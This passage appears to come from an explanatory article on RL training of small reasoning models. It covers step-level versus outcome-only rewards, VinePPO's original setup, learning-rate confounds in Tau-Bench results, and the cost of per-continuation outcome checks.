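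These results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, and most of the step-reward runs used one with 1.5 billion. In many of those runs, the length limit cut off 73% of the model's initial solutions, so every policy learned, in part, to finish within the limit. Singh and colleagues adapted published methods instead of reproducing them. They note that the original version of VinePPO, one of these methods, outperformed GRPO and reached a standard training method's peak accuracy in as little as a third of the time. That version sampled nine continuations at every reasoning step and started from models already fine-tuned on the task. The preregistration files are the researchers' own and aren't in a public registry.

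The baseline's learning rate mattered as much as the step reward. Doubling the learning rate of outcome-only training raised accuracy by 1.9 points on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. That gain was larger than the step reward's lead over outcome-only training on the larger model when both had the same number of updates. This makes it even harder to attribute the Tau-Bench results to the turn rewards, because those runs differed in learning rate by a factor of three.

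Each sampled continuation also needs its own outcome check, so sampling four continuations from each of five cuts adds 20 checks per solution. In mathematics, a program can do these checks with very little compute. If a physician had to do them, one solution would use up a tenth of the company's 200 labels.
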